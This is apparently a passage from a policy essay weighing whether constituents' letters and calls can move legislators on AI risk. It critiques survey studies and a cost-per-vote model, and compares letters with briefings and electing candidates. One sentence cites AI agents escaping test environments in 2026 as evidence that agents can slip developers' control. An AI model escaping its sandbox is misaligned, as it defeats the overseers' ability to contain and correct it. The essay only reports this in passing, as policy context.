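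One point is a large effect for a few paragraphs of text. But the officials answered a survey with no lobbyist, party leader or voter watching, and most of the more than 15,000 officials in the researchers' database did not take part. The researchers also expect partisan pressure to be stronger on high-profile issues. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, found that officials know more facts than the public but are just as divided over them along party lines. The findings are compatible, because evidence that moves both parties by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged.

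There is less settled evidence on AI risk to show legislators. According to *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), an article by AI researchers and policy experts, scams, privacy violations and bias already cause harm. The evidence on loss of control, AI-enabled biological attacks and large-scale job losses is partial, and experts' predictions about them differ widely. The escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 have strengthened the evidence that AI agents can get out of their developers' control, but they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

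A legislator can therefore find a distinguished expert for almost any view of extinction risk. Lee's officials saw findings that most specialists accepted, so we should not expect legislators to move as much when specialists disagree. Campaigners who quote Nobel laureates rely on the laureates' authority, and neither Lee nor Bergan tested whether that works when other authorities take the opposite side.

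### Does Congress follow what the public says about AI?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 with the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress sent in those years. An increase of one standard deviation in public tweets was associated with 22% more tweets from Congress in the same week. Congress averaged fewer than seven tweets about AI a week, so this is about one and a half extra tweets.

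Changes in Congress's tweeting were associated with only a 2% change in the public's, which Schiff takes as a sign that the public leads. The same-week comparison is weak evidence for that. The relationships in the two directions were about equally significant, as one would expect if they reflect a single correlation, and a total of seven tweets varies far more in percentage terms than a total of 31,000. A second analysis is more persuasive because it tests whether one week's tweets predict those of later weeks. In it, the public's attention predicted Congress's, but not the reverse. Schiff warns that some outside event may have driven both.

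The public's tweets about AI and innovation were associated with a 20% rise in Congress's tweets on that theme. For ethics, a category that includes safety, the rise was 13% and not statistically significant. Schiff correctly concludes that the public has no special influence on ethical questions, but the result doesn't show that the public has no influence on them. The 7-point gap between the two figures has a standard error of about 12 points, estimated from the published significance levels, so it could easily be due to chance.

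The share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half in three years, while among the public's AI tweets it rose from 5 or 6% to about 8%. Members seem to have picked the subject up from someone other than the people tweeting. Schiff (2022) called the AI agenda "primarily expert-driven" in an earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*. Both works use data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and people who used the hashtag #AI in 2018 were not typical voters.

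### How AI risk compares with the anti-bullying bill

The 12-point effect in Michigan came from one bill in favourable conditions. The table compares those conditions with those for AI risk in late 2026.

| Condition | Michigan's anti-bullying bill | AI risk | Effect to expect from contact on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Little publicity | Often in the news, but few people vote on it | Smaller than on an obscure bill |
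| Party lines | No clear party positions | Still forming | Smaller as positions harden |
| Opposing money | No known rival phone campaign | Well-funded groups on both sides | Probably smaller |
| A bill at hand | Heading for a vote | A few bills, rarely close to a vote | Much smaller without a bill |
| Level of government | State | State and national | Similar in states, smaller in Congress |
| Constituent's view as evidence | Voters know the problem | Experts disagree about the facts | Smaller on facts, similar on values |

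The 2026 evidence on how much voters care is thin. According to a report in The Verge from before the midterm elections, summarised in MFStrategies' political newsletter *The Impact*, most Americans wanted the government to regulate AI, but the issue wasn't changing how they voted. If legislators know this, a call in favour of regulation adds little to what they know about public opinion, and they have little reason to fear losing the caller's vote over it. A call from someone who clearly does vote on AI would be more informative because such voters are rare. The newsletter, which was published before the summer's security incidents, expected job losses to make the issue more prominent.

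According to the same newsletter, Leading the Future, a political group backed by the AI industry, has $140 million, while Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, has $50 million. None of the Michigan legislators who received the anti-bullying calls faced spending on that scale. But such money could also make constituent contact matter more, since members with donations from the other side seem most likely to go against their district when constituents aren't paying attention.

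Many messages about AI risk don't ask for a vote. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, ControlAI's form letter raised general concern about extinction, as did the one on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An office can log such a letter, send a sympathetic reply and have nothing further to do. The campaign for the AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by asking members to cosponsor the bill.

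State legislatures offer the conditions closest to those of the trials. But an AI law in one state can't control a developer that operates entirely elsewhere, and Congress has twice considered overriding state AI laws. CSMaP also found that state legislators take up the subjects that members of Congress discuss, so national arguments about AI are likely to reach them whatever their constituents write.

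The last condition depends on what the constituent is claiming. A voter's belief that AI could escape human control is poor evidence that it could, and a legislator may reasonably prefer to ask a computer scientist. Butler and Dynes found that officials assume people who disagree with them understand the issue less well, which is an easy assumption to make about a technical subject. But how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research or cheaper services is a question of values, on which a scientist has no more standing than a voter.

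### How AI acquires party lines

The strongest argument for contacting legislators soon comes from *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). The paper surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Both parties broadly supported action on AI, including some kinds of regulation that might have divided them. Legislators had no established party position to follow, and neither party owned the issue.

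Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators may see AI as a new kind of product or as something that worsens racial bias in policing.
- **The policy tool.** A task force offends almost nobody, but a regulator raises old arguments about the size of government.
- **The people who speak for it.** Both parties tend to accept academics, while civil rights groups or technology executives can put one side off.
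- **The policy area.** A bill on insurance pricing starts in calmer territory than one on criminal justice.

Sponsors can place a bill in the policy area where the parties fight least, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. They found fewer opportunities to do this as AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over, lobbying became better coordinated, and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it.

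The early agreement may look broader than it was. Only 129 of the 7,355 offices the researchers emailed answered the survey, and they chose their cases from laws that had passed, which excluded any bill that died in a party fight in 2020. These limits don't undermine the finding that agreement declined, which also fits the growing partisan divide in public opinion that the researchers cite.

AI risk seems to avoid some of these triggers. Democrats and Republicans have no long-standing quarrel over losing control of a machine, and the Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties. The remedies may not avoid them, since a licensing regime or a ban would give government considerable new powers. It also isn't obvious which party would take which side. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the researcher Heonuk Ha reports that Democrats in Congress have been both more active on AI bills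 and more positive about promoting the technology.

### What would it cost to change a vote on AI?

*Writing Your Representatives*, by Michael Dickens, estimates the cost of changing the result of a vote. The median estimates are $58 million for Congress and $3.1 million for California, mostly in volunteers' time. Dickens would pay $58 million, with some hesitation, for a federal version of California's or New York's law on advanced AI, and considered changing a result in California for $3.1 million "a great deal".

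Dickens's model starts from Bergan's two trials but assumes smaller effects than the 20 and 12 points they found. Dickens used congressional voting records to estimate how often a shift of a given size would have reversed a result. Combining these with the number of legislators gives the chance that one more message changes the outcome. For a state like Michigan, the median estimate is one changed outcome per 17,000 messages. For Congress, Dickens scaled this number up by population and doubled it, because Congress gets more mail and attention. The result is one changed outcome per 2.2 million messages, each costing about $26 if the sender has an above-average income and writes a personal letter.

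The trial provides a check on the Michigan number. Calling all 148 legislators 22 times takes 3,256 calls, so 17,000 messages would be enough for about five such campaigns. If the model is right, each campaign has nearly a one in five chance of reversing a result. Even if calls add the full 12 points, about one bill in five would have to be heading for a defeat narrow enough for 12% of legislators to overturn. This seems high, since leaders usually avoid holding votes they expect to lose.

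The scaling also looks odd. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, and doubling that gives 68, but the model's figure for Congress is about 130 times its figure for Michigan. The published ratios would fit a starting state of 5 or 6 million people, roughly midway between Michigan and New Hampshire. Starting from Michigan's real population would lower the estimated cost to about $30 million for Congress and $1.7 million for California, though these estimates would be accurate only if the other inputs were right.

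The size of the effect matters more. Cost is inversely proportional to it, so the published medians are easy to recompute:

| Effect of each message | Messages to change a result in Congress | Cost in Congress | Cost in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Dickens assumed | 2.2 million | $58 million | $3.1 million |
| Half | 4.4 million | $116 million | $6.2 million |
| A quarter | 8.8 million | $232 million | $12.4 million |
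| A tenth | 22 million | $580 million | $31 million |
| None | no number is enough | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it. Halving the estimate is a modest correction for this, although Dickens had already made some allowance. A quarter of the estimate would be about right if one in ten members of Congress is open to persuasion on AI, compared with four in ten Michigan legislators on bullying. With an effect that small, a campaign would need to send more than a tenth of all the messages that Congress is said to receive in a year.

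Dickens gives a 90% range of $4 million to $500 million for the cost in Congress. If messages had no effect, the cost would be infinite, so a top end of $500 million means the model puts the chance of no effect below 5%. Two trials by one researcher, neither of them on AI or in Congress, can't justify that much confidence. For a reader who thinks there is an even chance that messages do nothing on AI, the cost roughly doubles, because the expected number of successes halves.

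The model also estimates the cost of changing a vote, but most bills never come to a vote. If an AI bill has a one in five chance of reaching the floor, the expected cost of turning it into law this way is five times what it would be if a vote were certain. In Congress, the bill also has to pass both chambers. But letters might help a bill reach the floor, which the model leaves out.

Dickens estimates that form letters take about a tenth as much time as personalized messages, so they would be a better use of volunteers' time unless they have less than a tenth of the effect. That is possible, because congressional staff rate them very poorly. Neither kind of message reliably changes results in Congress under Dickens's model, which gives 19,000 messages, or roughly $500,000 worth of time, about a 1% chance of doing so.

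### Letters, briefings or elections?

The best reason to expect some of the Michigan effect to carry over to AI risk is that most legislators have yet to commit themselves. Legislators rarely abandon a declared position, and having to explain one seems to make people less open to the other side. On this argument, a dozen calls in 2026 could do more than a thousand in 2030. But uncommitted legislators are also open to persuasion by industry lobbyists and by colleagues who have read more about AI.

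Others would put the effort into briefing legislators. ControlAI says that nearly half the British politicians it briefed went on to back its statement, a far better result than it got from constituents' emails. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that briefing the first 70 took little more than half a year, usually with two staff in the room. Briefings also suit a subject that needs explaining. However, ControlAI had no comparison group, and in Camp and colleagues' experiments, lobbyists who supplied information had almost no effect. Dickens remains unsure which approach works better, but notes that those lobbyists approached each legislator only once or twice, while professionals say that influence comes from long relationships.

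A third group would rather give legislatures their own experts, who answer to members, not to a campaign. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that members could fund such a body at whatever level they like but don't seem to want to. Canada has a group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers, and Germany kept its parliamentary technology office. Some evidence suggests this kind of help works. According to *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, legislators' beliefs about what policies would cost were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate once they saw expert research.

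Constituent contact and briefings may help each other. García Martínez says constituents' emails helped the briefings, and a member who has been briefed is better able to understand constituents who call later. No one has measured either effect.

The strongest alternative to all of these is electing different people. Matsusaka finds that legislators mostly vote according to their own ideology, which suggests that choosing the legislator matters more than writing to them. Some AI safety supporters reached the same conclusion about Alex Bores, the New York assembly member behind the state's law on advanced AI, who ran for Congress. *Epistemic spot check* re-examines a model of how donations would change Bores's chance of winning the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where the primary effectively decides the seat.

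Evidence that money changes policy outcomes is also weak. According to Dickens's summary of the book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, neither lobbying spending nor political donations predicted which side won, possibly because the two sides' spending cancelled out. A new member has only one vote in 435, but one who came to Congress to work on AI will draft bills, recruit cosponsors and question witnesses for years. Phone calls can't make an indifferent member do that work.
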